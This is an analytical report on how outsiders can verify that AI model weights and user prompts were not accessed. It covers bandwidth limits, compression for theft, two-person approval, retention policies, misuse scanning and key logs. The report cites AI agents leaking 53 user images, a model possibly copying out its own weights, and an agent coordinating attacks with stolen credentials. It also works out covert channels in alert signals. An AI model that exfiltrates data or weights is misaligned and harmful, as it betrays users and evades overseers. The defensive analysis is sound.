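Planted secrets do little to protect model weights, because a thief can run a stolen model on a private machine the owner will never see. In other respects, weights are easier to guard than prompts. A company has only a few valuable models, and each is a very large file or set of files that stays useful for months or years. *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) concentrated on weights partly because their size makes unauthorised copying easier to monitor or prevent. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (RAND, 2026) contrasts weights with the know-how behind better models, some of which a person can pass on in a brief conversation.

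Stolen model weights can't be recovered, even if an access log reveals the theft a week later and identifies the thief. RAND counts at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked irreversibly.

Staff who train, test and study a model use its weights every day, so a developer can rarely claim that nobody accessed them. A more realistic claim is that nobody, including authorized staff, could take a copy away.

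### Copying, running and imitating a model

Someone who copies the weights file has the whole model and can use it without restrictions or monitoring. A customer who runs the model on the company's servers gets only its responses, and the company can still refuse requests or close the account.

A competitor can also imitate a model without accessing its weights, by training another model on its responses. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (Brown, Rivera and colleagues, 2026) notes that such imitations usually perform significantly worse than the original, and cites earlier research that recovered the exact final layer of a model using only its public interface.

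Confidential computing doesn't prevent imitation, because a TEE that works perfectly still sends the model's responses to customers. A company could therefore truthfully say that nobody copied its weights even if a competitor had imitated the model. Evidence of imitation is in the records of customers' use. RAND recommends limiting how fast each account can query the model and looking for suspicious patterns across many accounts.

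### Research without a copy of the file

The strongest control for a finished model that only answers prompts is to decrypt its weights only inside a TEE, as in the design by Anthropic and Irregular. An outsider can then check the attestation of the program that decrypts them, and the key service's log records each release of the key. But researchers need more than the model's responses, because they may want to adjust the weights or examine the numbers inside the model as it runs.

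RAND describes three ways to let researchers work with a model's weights without giving them the file. The company can offer a small set of functions that its security team has reviewed. It can let researchers run any code they like on a machine that sends out very little data. Or it can let them work freely in an isolated room, with no network connection and no storage devices going in or out.

The reviewed functions are hard to make safe. If a function returns one weight at a time, a researcher could extract the weights by calling it a trillion times. RAND adds that an engineer could also extract them if allowed to choose the formula that scores the model's errors. A reviewer therefore has to consider what someone could learn from many calls, as well as from one. RAND acknowledges that popular debugging and interpretability tools (software for studying how a model works internally) meet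 none of its three conditions, because they give full access to the weights. A company whose researchers use such tools on an ordinary network can claim only that nobody took a copy of the weights.

The same problem arises inside the chips. Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026), in *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, warn that current accelerators can't stop someone from combining permitted operations to commit a theft. Their document is a first draft from the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit that works with security staff from AI companies. It suggests running only GPU programs that reviewers have checked separately and in combination.

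### Approval by two people

Some work does require a full copy, for example when a company opens a new data centre. RAND recommends that several people, including a senior executive, approve each copy. Thiergart and colleagues want two people to authorise critical operations on the most sensitive weights, and suggest enforcing this cryptographically. One simple method splits the decryption key K into two shares. The first, A, is a random string of bits, and the second is

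B = K ⊕ A,

where ⊕ compares two bits and gives 1 if they differ and 0 if they match. Combining the shares gives A ⊕ B = K, but either share alone reveals nothing about K. Neither holder can decrypt the weights without the other, even as an administrator. If both holders also sign each request, an outsider gets a record of who approved it.

How much this helps depends on the number of people who can approve. If each has an independent 1% chance of being willing to steal the model, then among 100 people there is a 63% chance that at least one is willing and a 26% chance that at least two are. Among 20 people, the chances are 18% and 1.7%. These figures are only illustrations, and two dishonest employees would still have to find each other, but the figures support RAND's suggestion that no more than 20 people should be able to make copies. Some of RAND's experts thought weights couldn't be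 secure unless the number of people with access fell to the low tens, while others considered that unnecessary or unworkable.

Two-person approval fails if someone can bypass it, and RAND warns about commands that force a change through and about direct access to the underlying files. An outsider should therefore ask to see a failed attempt by one administrator to act alone, as well as a list of successful approvals.

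### How long a copy takes to leave

A model with one trillion parameters (individual weights), each stored in one byte, takes up 1 TB, or 8 trillion bits. Copying it out at 1 gigabit per second takes about 2.2 hours, so a theft that starts at midnight would finish before most staff arrive. At 10 megabits per second it takes about 9 days, which gives the company time to notice. Security teams therefore limit how fast data can leave the machines that hold weights.

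Compression makes the copy smaller and therefore faster to steal. RAND notes that models still work reasonably well with 4 bits per parameter. Brown and colleagues compressed much further, because a thief can spend time repairing the model afterwards. They reduced a model with 1.5 billion parameters to 1.15 bits per parameter and then retrained it briefly. Its accuracy on MMLU, a standard test of knowledge, fell by only 1.6%.

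They describe this as 16-fold compression, although going from 16 bits per parameter to 1.15 is nearer 14-fold. A model that already uses one byte per parameter would shrink only about 7-fold. They also suggest that a larger model might shrink to 0.1 bits per parameter, but they base that estimate on how closely the compressed numbers matched the originals, which is weaker evidence than testing a restored model.

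The table applies these figures to the trillion-parameter model. The last column uses 400 KB per hour, one of RAND's examples of a strict limit for researchers.

| Bits per parameter | Size | At 1 Gbit/s | At 10 Mbit/s | At 400 KB per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 (original) | 1 TB | 2.2 hours | 9.3 days | 285 years |
| 4 | 500 GB | 1.1 hours | 4.6 days | 143 years |
| 1.15 (tested on a small model) | 144 GB | 19 minutes | 32 hours | 41 years |
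| 0.1 (speculative) | 12.5 GB | 1.7 minutes | 2.8 hours | 3.6 years |

A limit of 10 megabits per second therefore offers much less protection than the uncompressed size suggests. RAND advises companies to assume that the effective size is at most a tenth of the actual size. The strict limit still protects the weights well unless the speculative figure is right, and even then the theft would take more than three years, by which time the model might be out of date.

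A thief may try to leak the weights slowly, perhaps hidden in ordinary responses. Brown and colleagues assume that the company has a fixed probability p of noticing on any given day, so the theft goes unnoticed for T days with probability (1 − p)ᵀ. If p is 1%, a thief who needs 9 days succeeds 91% of the time, and one who needs 90 days succeeds 40% of the time. But a slower leak may also be harder to notice. If halving the speed also halves p, the thief's chance of success hardly changes. A limit is most convincing when it makes the theft take longer than the model stays worth stealing.

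The limit also has to apply to all users' combined output. RAND gives the example of capping total output at 1% of the weights' size per year, which is 10 GB for this model. It also suggests that 50 researchers could each have a quota of 1 GB a month. Those quotas add up to 600 GB a year, 60 times the cap. An intruder who took over all 50 accounts could remove the 144 GB version in about three months.

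Public services are harder to limit. If customers receive a billion tokens a day at about 4 bytes each, 4 GB leaves the servers daily. RAND's example of a hardware limit for high-security systems is 5% of the weights' size per year. For this model, that would be 50 GB, which the service would use up in less than two weeks. RAND's experts argued heatedly about such limits, which some considered incredibly useful and others thought ineffective and severely harmful to legitimate use. Thiergart and colleagues accept that their own limit works only if the model is much larger than the output people need from it. They suggest removing the model's intermediate reasoning before a response leaves the servers, so that less data counts toward the limit.

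A strict limit on how much data can leave the room provides unusually good evidence where it is practical. An inspector can examine the outgoing cables and measure their capacity without trusting the company's software. Tamper-resistant counters on the cables can also record how much data leaves. If they record 2 GB in a year, no complete copy of a trillion-parameter model left through those cables, even at 0.1 bits per parameter.

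The counters don't cover a disk that someone carries out of the building. They also can't fully rule out a partial copy. RAND warns that a quarter of some models' weights might be enough to provide dangerous capabilities, and at 0.1 bits per parameter, a quarter of this model would be only about 3 GB.

If someone steals the weights, a watermark, which is a pattern hidden in the weights themselves, can help the owner prove where a copy came from. Brown and colleagues found watermarking the cheapest and most promising of the three defences they studied. But the owner must first obtain the stolen weights to examine them.

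### RAND's five security levels

RAND's levels describe which attackers a system should be able to stop. Each level includes all the measures of the levels below it. The table lists some of the measures that matter most for verification.

| Level | Attackers it should stop | Measures that apply to weights |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | A log of which account accessed the weights and when |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making opportunistic attempts | Storage on servers only; a log that nobody can edit |
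| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Narrow interfaces; several approvers for each full copy |
| SL4 | Most operations by leading state-backed groups | Confidential computing; output limits and log protection in hardware |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | Storage on a completely isolated network, with very little data leaving it |

RAND first calls for confidential computing at security level 4 (SL4) and sets three conditions. The trusted execution environment (TEE) must resist physical attacks. It must generate the key that encrypts the weights and keep that key inside. It must run only audited, signed code that outputs nothing except the model's responses.

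RAND wrote in mid-2024 that confidential computing on GPUs was not ready for production. That is now out of date, because NVIDIA sells several GPUs that support it. The first condition is still a problem, because the guarantees of commercial products do not cover physical attacks such as TEE.fail. A company could therefore use the best available hardware and still not meet RAND's description of SL4.

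RAND considered SL5 impossible in 2024. The SL5 Task Force wants AI companies to be able to reach it by 2028 or 2029, and its draft covers only the measures that take years to prepare, such as buildings and new chips.

### What companies say about their weights

When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it said that it had more than 100 security controls, including a requirement that two people approve access to weights. It also described "preliminary egress bandwidth controls", which limit the data leaving the secure systems that hold the weights. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) says that these measures protect against attackers other than states, so it doesn't claim that the weights were safe from a capable intelligence agency.

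Anthropic has since published broader plans in its Frontier Safety Roadmap, which lists preventing the theft, sabotage or manipulation of its models as a goal. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an outside analysis of the company's safety policy by GovAI, reports that one goal was to launch research projects aimed at unprecedented levels of security. Anthropic said in April 2026 that it had launched them. GovAI also notes that Anthropic calls the Roadmap's goals "no hard commitments", so they are weak evidence of how well the weights are protected now.

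Two other developers tie their security measures to how capable a model is. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, in its 2025 versions, recommends security levels based on RAND's, with stricter ones for models that could speed up or automate AI research. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, as revised in April 2025, requires stronger security once a model reaches its "High" capability threshold. These documents describe what the companies intend to do, so an outsider would need other evidence that they did it.

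Outside review is one possible source of evidence. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) now allows the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps oversee the company, to request external review of the company's risk reports and approve the reviewers. The policy also has a section on the reviewers' access. Reviewing a report can test its reasoning, but confirming that nobody could copy the weights would take more hands-on work. RAND's Security Level 4 (SL4) includes programs that continually try to send data out of the protected system, and a team that looks for creative ways to do the same. An outsider would learn more from the results of such tests than from a list of controls.

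### What the law requires

The EU's AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to maintain adequate cybersecurity for the models and the buildings and machines they run on. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, is a voluntary way to show compliance. Companies that sign its safety and security chapter agree to name the kinds of attacker they intend to stop, including insiders. They also agree to protect unreleased weights with measures that include a register of every device that stores them, encryption, and confidential computing where appropriate. They agree to report a serious cybersecurity breach, including the theft of weights or a model copying itself out of their systems, within five days of learning that their model was involved.

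California's SB 53, passed in 2025, requires large developers to publish how they protect unreleased weights from unauthorised modification or transfer by insiders or outsiders. They must also report critical safety incidents to the state, normally within 15 days, but unauthorised access to weights counts as such an incident only if it results in death or bodily injury.

Neither the Code nor SB 53 requires a company to prove that nobody copied its weights. A company can't report a theft it hasn't noticed, so the absence of a report is weak evidence that no theft occurred unless the company can reliably detect theft.

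### Why training is harder to enclose

In principle, confidential computing can protect training as well as inference. In *Security for AI with Confidential Computing*, Bursell describes running the training program and its data in a TEE and attaching the attestation to the finished model, so that users can trace where the model came from. Bursell heads the Confidential Computing Consortium, an industry group that promotes the technology.

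Training a frontier model this way is much harder than serving one. Serving can use the same small program for months and send out only text. During training, thousands of accelerators repeatedly exchange updates that can be as large as the model itself. A limit that stops the weights from leaving a building would also stop two buildings from training a model together in the usual way. Thiergart and colleagues propose keeping each group of machines that holds weights in one building and sending larger transfers on encrypted disks. They warn that this rule may make training across several sites infeasible, and speculate that couriers could instead carry the updates once a day.

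Researchers also change training code constantly, and each change produces a new measurement that someone must approve. The draft standard bans interactive programming on the machines that hold the weights, which would be a big change for researchers used to testing ideas as they go. RAND adds that popular machine-learning software would probably fail a strict security review because it depends on so many other programs.

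Training also leaves more copies to track. The software regularly saves the unfinished model so that a crash doesn't waste weeks of work, and each copy saved late in training may be nearly as valuable as the final model. A speaker in *Security*, an undated talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, said that developers sometimes still kept weights on researchers' own hardware and laptops. If a company protects a model with confidential computing only after training it, logs are the company's only evidence that no one accessed the weights in the months before it destroyed the last unprotected copy.

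### AI agents as insiders

Thiergart and colleagues say an AI model could try to copy its own weights out, either because it pursues aims its developers didn't intend or because an attacker has taken control of it. They call this "a distinct form of insider threat". The model doesn't have to break in if an engineer has already given it credentials. An agent can also cause a leak by accident, as one did at Together AI.

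AI agents weaken controls that depend on counting people. RAND's limit of 20 people who can copy weights does little to restrict access if each of them runs dozens of agents with the same permissions. Two-person approval is also weaker if one engineer's agent writes a request and another engineer's agent approves it, because both agents may run on the same model and share a flaw, or follow the same malicious instruction. Requiring each person to confirm with a physical security key would help, provided they read what they are approving.

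The draft standard lets models design and run research experiments, but only on confined machines outside the area that holds the weights. An agent on those machines can query the model but can't open its weights file. The draft doesn't yet include measures specifically against misaligned models, because its defences against states largely provide the same protection.

That is a reasonable argument for limiting outbound bandwidth, which slows a model as much as a human spy. It is weaker for the parts of the draft that rely on vetting staff, because an employer can interview a job applicant's former colleagues but has no equivalent check on a newly trained model.

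## Verifying non-access to user prompts while screening for misuse

Limits on outgoing data protect model weights because models are so large, but they do little for prompts. A limit of 400 KB per hour could delay the theft of a trillion-parameter model for years but would still allow about 100 prompts of 4 KB to leak every hour. Prompts also belong to many different people, so keeping most of them private doesn't help the customers whose prompts leaked.

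### Where the copies go

An AI company may copy one prompt for several purposes, and a different set of staff and programs can usually access each copy. A log that shows no unauthorized access to one copy therefore doesn't show whether anyone accessed the others without authorization.

| Copy | Why it exists | Evidence an outsider would need |
|---|---|---|
| Chat history | The user may want to return to the conversation | A log of reads from the database and its backups |
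| Prompt cache | The service can skip calculations it has already done for the same opening text | The deletion schedule, and tests that one customer can't use another's entries |
| Abuse-monitoring store | The company looks for misuse | A log of access by reviewers and by scanning programs |
| Training set | The company improves later models | A list of the conversations included, and records of who or what used the set |
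| Third-party tool | A search engine or other service needs part of the prompt | The third party's own records |

The AI company often has no control over what the last row covers. Mediafax reports that, according to OpenAI's documentation, data sent to an outside service over a network connection may be subject to that service's retention rules.

### How 53 images got out

In September 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had posted 53 images from ChatGPT users on image-hosting sites. *OpenAI agents posted user images online, disclose dozens of third party incidents* (Mills, 2026) describes this as the first publicly known case of the company's agents mishandling user data. The agents had sent the images out of OpenAI's internal training and testing systems, so a complete and accurate log of staff opening the users' chats could have had no entries.

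The images came from accounts whose owners had not opted out of training. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI’s rogue agents leaked 53 user images and hit US agency sites*, reports that OpenAI removes account details from such data and then filters out names, contact details and account numbers. But a photograph can identify someone without a name, and OpenAI would not tell Reuters whether the images showed real people or when the agents had posted them. The links were not publicly listed, but an unlisted link normally works for anyone who has it, so only the hosting companies' records could show who opened the images.

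OpenAI said this was "not an appropriate use of this data" and that it had worked with the hosts to remove most of the images. PetaPixel's *OpenAI Says Agents Leaked 53 Private Images From ChatGPT Users* (2026) reports that OpenAI could not notify the people affected because its technical approach and privacy policy prevent it from linking the images to them. OpenAI also declined to explain how it had determined that the images came from users.

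De-identification had therefore made the leak harder to investigate, as it may have done for the drafts in the Navier–Stokes dispute. OpenAI could reduce the problem by publishing a hash of each image's pixels, so that users could check their own files against the hashes without OpenAI identifying anyone. The hashes would not match if OpenAI had resized or otherwise altered the images.

The figure of 53 includes only the cases OpenAI had found by then, and the company expected its review to take months. Business customers have better evidence that their files were not among the images, because OpenAI does not train on their data unless an administrator opts in.

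### Zero data retention is a promise

Zero data retention (ZDR) removes more copies than opting out of training does. OpenAI offers ZDR to eligible API customers and also promises that its staff cannot review those customers' prompts or responses. It doesn't offer ZDR for the Free, Go, Plus and Pro versions of ChatGPT.

Keeping less data reduces how much an intruder can take. Suppose a customer sends 10,000 requests a day and each takes 30 seconds to process. If the provider deletes each request after processing it, it holds an average of 10,000 × 30 / 86,400, or about 3.5, at any moment. If it keeps every request for 30 days, it holds 300,000. An intruder who copies everything at a single moment gets only what the provider holds then. An intruder who stays for a whole day gets about 10,000 requests if the provider deletes them after processing, and about 310,000 if it keeps them for 30 days.

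However, ZDR is a policy, and an ordinary server doesn't prevent the operator's software from saving a prompt. Customers can't inspect every disk for copies of a prompt or watch the provider delete it. They have to rely on the contract, audits of the provider's settings, and tests with planted secrets. Some of those secrets leaked from requests marked ZDR.

A technical guarantee of zero data retention (ZDR) would need attested software that cannot write a prompt to disk or send it anywhere except to the model and back to the user. Even then, not retaining prompts is different from not accessing them. A provider could let an engineer read every prompt before deleting it seconds later, or store encrypted prompts for years without being able to read them. OpenAI's Private Inference is meant to prevent access during processing as well, but it was still in early testing in November 2026.

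### Why screening needs a memory

OpenAI and Anthropic argue that some misuse is visible only across several requests. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* gives an example from Aleah Houze, OpenAI's head of product policy. Someone asks about a weakness in a company's software in one conversation, then asks about remote access or what security tools can detect in another. Each question is ordinary for a security engineer, but together they may be preparation for an attack.

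Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* also mentions best-of-N jailbreaking, in which an attacker sends hundreds of slight variations of a forbidden request, hoping one gets through. Help Net Security's *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* (2026) describes a more elaborate, real operation against roughly 50 organisations, in which an AI agent gave attack tasks to other agents and kept stolen credentials between sessions.

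A system that deletes everything after each request can't connect the requests. Sanchit Vir Gogia, an analyst quoted in CBINEWS's *OpenAI新增AI安全层，在不保留企业数据的前提下检测滥用* (2026), observes that detecting behaviour over time requires remembering something over time. To catch Houze's example without storing prompts, a provider could keep three yes-or-no bits for each account, one each for software weaknesses, remote access and avoiding detection, and raise an alert when all three are "yes".

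But such marks catch only patterns that somebody anticipated. If investigators discover a new method of attack on the 20th of the month, they can't work out from three bits who used it on the 5th, whereas they could search the earlier conversations if the text had been stored. The marks also barely help a reviewer tell an attacker from a security engineer. These limits are the best argument for keeping the content itself, but they don't determine who should keep it.

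### Three ways to store and scan the content

Anthropic's first answer was to require, from 9 June 2026, 30 days' retention of prompts and responses for Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5 and later models of similar ability, including for customers who had zero data retention (ZDR). On 19 August OpenAI previewed Private Safety Processing, which scans content that customers store themselves or whose encryption keys they control. Anthropic announced a similar system, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards (EFS), on 1 September and opened a public beta on 23 November. In the meantime, eligible customers could use Fable 5 and its successor, Fable 5.1, with ZDR.

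| | Anthropic's 30-day rule | Anthropic's EFS | OpenAI's Private Safety Processing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where the content is stored | With Anthropic, or with the cloud host for Amazon Bedrock and Google Cloud customers | The customer's own cloud account, for 30 days | The customer's infrastructure; OpenAI was also developing storage of its own |
| Who controls the keys | Anthropic, unless an eligible customer adds its own | The customer | The customer |
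| What the AI company's staff receive | Approved reviewers can read flagged conversations | An alert and some metadata | The alert's category and severity |
| Who can dispute an alert | No appeal process described | The customer reviews the conversations and reports back | The customer, who may choose to share content |
| Stated exceptions | Anthropic keeps flagged or legally required content longer | None for child abuse images | OpenAI keeps and reviews images flagged as possible child sexual abuse material |

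Anthropic says that, by default, none of its staff can read conversations retained under the 30-day rule. Approved reviewers can open them in certain cases, such as after an automated flag, but they can't suppress or change the log of each access. This audit property protects a customer against a dishonest reviewer, but Anthropic runs the log, so an outsider would still need evidence that every route to the stored data goes through it. *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic's Data Retention Policies* adds that Anthropic can keep flagged content for up to two years under its general policy.

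EFS moves both the stored content and the job of reviewing it to the customer. When the software flags a pattern, it creates a report called a Safety Case. According to Abdullahi, in *Anthropic's Claude Misuse Beta*, the report includes the category of harm, the status of the case and the identifiers of the flagged transcripts. It contains no prompts or responses. The customer's security team looks up the transcripts in its own storage.

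Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* describes customer-owned storage, customer-managed keys and fully automated review as separate options that each customer has to turn on. An outsider therefore can't tell from the name EFS alone which protections apply, so an auditor should ask which ones a customer had enabled, and from what date.

In its first announcement, Anthropic said that alerts go directly to the customer. Metz reports in *Anthropic introduces zero data retention option for firms using advanced AI* that Anthropic also receives an alert, but without access to the related data. That is close to what OpenAI described in August, so the two companies now differ less than they appeared to in their public argument about retention.

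### Holding the key and using it

Even when the customer holds the encryption key, the scanning software can decrypt the data, because the customer has to let it use the key to read the conversations. *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic’s Data Retention Policies* similarly distinguishes, for both companies, a promise that employees can't see the data from a promise that the company's systems can't. It also found that neither company had explained how its software reads data that the company says it can't see.

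Metz reports that in EFS, the cloud service runs Anthropic's software, which does occasional 15-minute scans of the stored data. On Amazon Bedrock and Google's own platform, the cloud provider operates the safeguards and the data stays in its environment. This keeps the content off Anthropic's servers, but customers must trust the cloud provider to run the software Anthropic supplied and to give nothing else access to the key.

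The customer's own key records offer a partial check. Anthropic's *What are customer-managed encryption keys (CMEK)?*, which describes such keys for stored chats and files, says that the customer's cloud host logs every operation Anthropic performs with the key. If EFS keys work the same way, a customer could compare the log with the times of the scans. Any use of the key when no scan was running would need an explanation, but use during a scan would look normal even if the program also copied a conversation somewhere else.

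Customer storage also creates a safety risk, because an attacker who steals an administrator's password could delete incriminating transcripts before the next scan. To guard against this, the provider could keep a hash of each exchange, mixed with a secret random number so that nobody could work out the text by guessing. The scanner would then detect a missing or altered transcript, and the provider would store 32 bytes per exchange instead of the conversation.

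### Who should see a flagged conversation

The argument for letting the provider read flagged conversations is that alerts are hard to judge. Suppose 10 conversations in a million belong to attacks, and the software catches 9 of them but also flags one in 1,000 of the innocent ones. It will produce about 1,000 false alerts and 9 correct ones, and somebody has to tell them apart. A provider's specialists see attacks on many customers and may recognise a method that one customer's security team has never encountered.

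A provider also can't always trust what the customer reports. A customer whose account was stolen has good reason to investigate honestly, but a customer who is the attacker will report that the conversations were harmless. The provider will then have only the alert as evidence of misuse. It can still close the account, but it risks punishing an innocent customer.

Those 1,000 false alerts are also the best reason to keep the provider's staff from reading conversations. Under the 30-day rule, the alerts could lead Anthropic's reviewers to read hundreds of innocent conversations, including legal advice or unpublished drug-safety reports. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* (2026) explains that many regulated customers already have staff cleared to see such material, and that these customers objected to who did the reviewing.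 The ARC Prize Foundation, which tests AI reasoning, declined to run its verified tests on Fable 5 because that would have exposed its private questions.

Anthropic acknowledged in a risk report that its rule would be unpopular and that it could lose business as a result, which is some evidence that it believed its security argument. Its reasons support keeping content for "a meaningful period of time", but Help Net Security notes that Anthropic never argued for 30 days in particular. Anthropic also hasn't said how long a stretch of traffic the EFS software examines at once, so outsiders can't work out how far apart an attacker would have to space requests to avoid detection.

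Judging by EFS, Anthropic no longer seems to consider it essential to hold the content or have its staff read it. Determining whether EFS catches as many attacks would require detection rates for both systems on the same simulated attacks.

Appeals are the weak point of OpenAI's design. OpenAI may act on an alert without seeing the conversation, and a customer can share the relevant content to challenge the decision. Sharing is voluntary, but a company that has lost access to a service it depends on may feel it has little choice. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to monitor for AI misuse* notes that OpenAI gave few details about how it would handle false positives.

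### Suspected child abuse images

OpenAI's staff can see some customer content even under zero data retention (ZDR). US law requires online providers to report apparent child sexual abuse material, though it doesn't require them to search for it. OpenAI keeps images its systems flag and has people review them. It sends its reports to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, an American clearing house that passes them to the police. The reports may include the image and information about the user, according to OpenAI's child-safety report for the first half of 2025.

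The exception is narrow and has an obvious justification, but it means that a wrongly flagged medical photograph could reach a human reviewer. The claim that "no one at OpenAI can see ZDR content" is therefore too broad. A log of these reviews, including the number of false alarms, would let customers judge how often this happens. Anthropic's announcement of EFS doesn't mention such images, although the reporting law applies to other AI companies too.

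### How much a signal can carry

Both companies send themselves a small signal, not the content. This signal can still leak a lot if the software that computes it is written to hide content in it. Suppose the software gives each request one of 16 values, "no alert" or one of 15 kinds of alert. Each value carries at most log₂ 16 = 4 bits, so the values for a million requests can carry 4 million bits, or 500 kB, which is about 80,000 words of plain text.

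Computers store the letter N as the number 78, which is 4 × 16 + 14. A scanner rigged to leak an N would give the next request the value 4 and the one after it the value 14. Whoever received the two values could then reconstruct the letter. A 40-character AWS secret key holds about 240 bits, so at 4 bits per request, 60 requests would be enough to leak it.

A customer who saw all the signals would soon notice that nearly every request had raised an alert. A limit on the number of alerts makes the channel much smaller. If a share q of requests may raise one, the most that each request can carry on average is

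−q log₂ q − (1 − q) log₂(1 − q) + q log₂ 15 bits.

The first two terms measure what the scanner can convey by choosing which requests to flag, and the third measures what it can convey by choosing the kind of alert.

| Limit on alerts | Bits per request | Capacity of a million requests | Requests needed to leak a 240-bit key |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 500 kB | 60 |
| 1 in 100 | 0.12 | 15 kB | About 2,000 |
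| 1 in 1,000 | 0.015 | 1.9 kB | About 16,000 |

A limit of one alert in 1,000 would prevent bulk copying of prompts, but passwords could still leak. The calculation also assumes that the signal carries only the 4-bit value. The scanner could hide information in the exact time of each alert or in any other field it fills in. If it could choose a 128-bit transcript identifier, that field alone would carry 32 times as much information as the 4-bit value. The customer's storage system should therefore assign the identifiers, and alerts should go out at fixed times.

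Counting bits also doesn't measure how valuable they are. A scanner could use one particular alert to mean that a bank's lawyers had mentioned a certain takeover target, and that single bit could be worth millions. Even a genuine alert reveals something, such as that a drug company's staff are asking about dangerous pathogens. A system that sends alerts about content can't satisfy noninterference, because the alerts depend on the secret content. At most, it can guarantee that nothing leaves except the result of a known and approved rule.

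To check that guarantee, an outsider has to verify the code that computes the signal. The scanner could run in a TEE, and an attestation could show which version is running. But if the scanner uses a trained classifier, much of the rule is in the classifier's weights, so reading the source code won't reveal a secret trigger. The provider also has a good reason not to publish the classifier, because attackers could test inputs against it until they found a way to evade it.

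One solution is to put a small, public program between the classifier and the outside world. It would accept only the 16 permitted values, enforce the limit on alerts and send them on a fixed schedule. Outsiders could then confirm the maximum leak without seeing the classifier. They would still need a trusted reviewer to test the classifier for targeted triggers, and to test it again whenever the provider updated it for new kinds of attack. Tetali's *Improving Safety with Privacy*, an abstract for a talk about OpenAI's work in this area, proposes confidential computing and attestation for safety checks. It lists appeals and software updates among the difficulties.

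OpenAI didn't say in its preview whether customers will be able to verify the scanner. It planned to start the rollout and publish a technical white paper in September 2026. The Next Web observed in August, in *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention*, that until the paper appeared, nobody outside OpenAI could check the claim that the system finds patterns without anyone there reading the content.

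### Courts and government demands

Any existing copy of user data can be subject to a legal demand. In the last six months of 2025, OpenAI received 75 government requests for the content of users' data and disclosed data in response to 62, covering 84 accounts. It received another 224 requests for information other than content and disclosed data in 146 cases. Zero data retention (ZDR) would leave little content to disclose.

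Civil courts can also order a company to stop deleting user data, as a New York court did with OpenAI in 2025 in *The New York Times*' copyright case. OpenAI said the order did not affect ZDR customers because it had never stored their data. A company's deletion policy is evidence only of what it normally does, so an outsider should also ask whether any court order was in force at the time.

Customer-held storage changes who is likely to receive the demand. US courts can require a party in a lawsuit to produce documents under its control, even if another company stores them. A bank that uses EFS controls 30 days of its employees' conversations with Claude, so someone suing the bank could ask for them. With ZDR, neither the AI provider nor the bank's EFS storage would have held a copy. *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic’s Data Retention Policies* points out that neither company has addressed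 whether someone suing it could also obtain these logs.

### Records that privacy law requires

Privacy law can require a company to record access to data even if it deletes the data quickly. HIPAA, the main US law on health privacy, applies to hospitals, insurers and the companies that handle patient records for them. Its Security Rule requires "audit controls", meaning hardware, software or procedures that record and examine activity in systems that contain or use electronic health information. An AI service that processes a hospital's prompts uses that information even under zero data retention (ZDR), so it still needs audit controls.

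Logging access is compatible with keeping prompts private if the log records who sent or opened a prompt, and when, without copying the text. HIPAA leaves the details of the log to the organisation, so compliance doesn't show that the log is complete. HIPAA also rarely applies when someone pastes her own test results into a consumer chatbot, because the chatbot's provider is not working for a hospital.

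Several duties under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) are hard to meet without records, although the regulation has no rule headed "audit controls". An organisation must be able to demonstrate that it complies, protect personal data in proportion to the risk, and test its protections regularly. A company that processes data for a customer must also allow that customer to audit it. The GDPR also forbids keeping personal data in identifiable form for longer than its purpose requires, so a provider that stores every prompt for 30 days has to justify that period.

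The GDPR also lets people ask about access to their own data. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled on a request from a customer and former employee of the Finnish bank Pankki S, who wanted to know who had looked at his records. The court held that people are entitled to learn when and why an organisation consulted their data, but can't normally demand the names of the employees who did so on its instructions. A European ChatGPT or Claude user could make a similar request about conversations stored under her account. However, a company that has removed the link between a conversation and its author, as OpenAI had with the 53 images, may be unable to find the entries.

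## Combining attested machines, key logs and outside auditors

Confidential computing and access logs have different gaps. An attestation shows what a machine is running now, but it helps someone checking a year later only if it was saved. An access log can miss a restored backup or a copy of a server's memory. A company can close much of both gaps by encrypting the data and keeping the key in a hardware security module, a tamper-resistant device that can use keys without revealing them. The module releases the data's key only to attested machines and records each release before sending the key.

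### Why key releases cover so many routes

An encrypted backup is unreadable without a recorded key release, and the trusted execution environment (TEE) prevents administrators, debugging tools and memory dumps from exposing plaintext in memory. If the company encrypted the data from the start and no other copy of the key exists, someone can get the plaintext only through a recorded key release or through the approved software.

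*Keypad*, by Geambasu, John and colleagues, applied the logging half of this idea to stolen laptops in 2011. Each file has its own key on a remote server. When somebody opens a file, the server logs the file's identifier and the time before it sends the key, and the laptop erases the key soon afterwards. Even a thief who knows the owner's password can't open a file without leaving a log entry. *Keypad* doesn't cover text that a program already holds in memory, which a TEE protects on a server.

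One key per model is enough for weights, because few machines load them. For prompts, a company could give each conversation its own key, so that each log entry shows which conversation someone could read. Ten million conversations a day, each opened once, would produce about 116 key releases a second, far below the 1,750 entries a second that Crosby and Wallach's prototype log could handle. Nearly all of these releases would go to servers answering customers, so the log would have to mark releases to staff tools separately.

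Customers may not trust the company to keep the log honestly. Ryan (2017), in *Making Decryption Accountable*, proposes a device that checks the log itself, using the hash-tree proofs described earlier. The device remembers the root of the log as it last saw it, and each decryption takes four steps:

1. The company adds its decryption request to the log.
2. It gives the device the new root, a proof that the log contains the request, and a proof that the new log extends the old one.
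3. The device checks both proofs and refuses to decrypt if either fails.
4. The device decrypts the data and stores the new root.

The company could still show the device one log and its customers another. To expose this, the device signs its current root together with a value nobody could have predicted, such as the date and that day's closing figure from a stock exchange. Customers then compare the signed root with their own copy of the log. Ryan adds that customers who can't get a signed root should assume the arrangement has failed.

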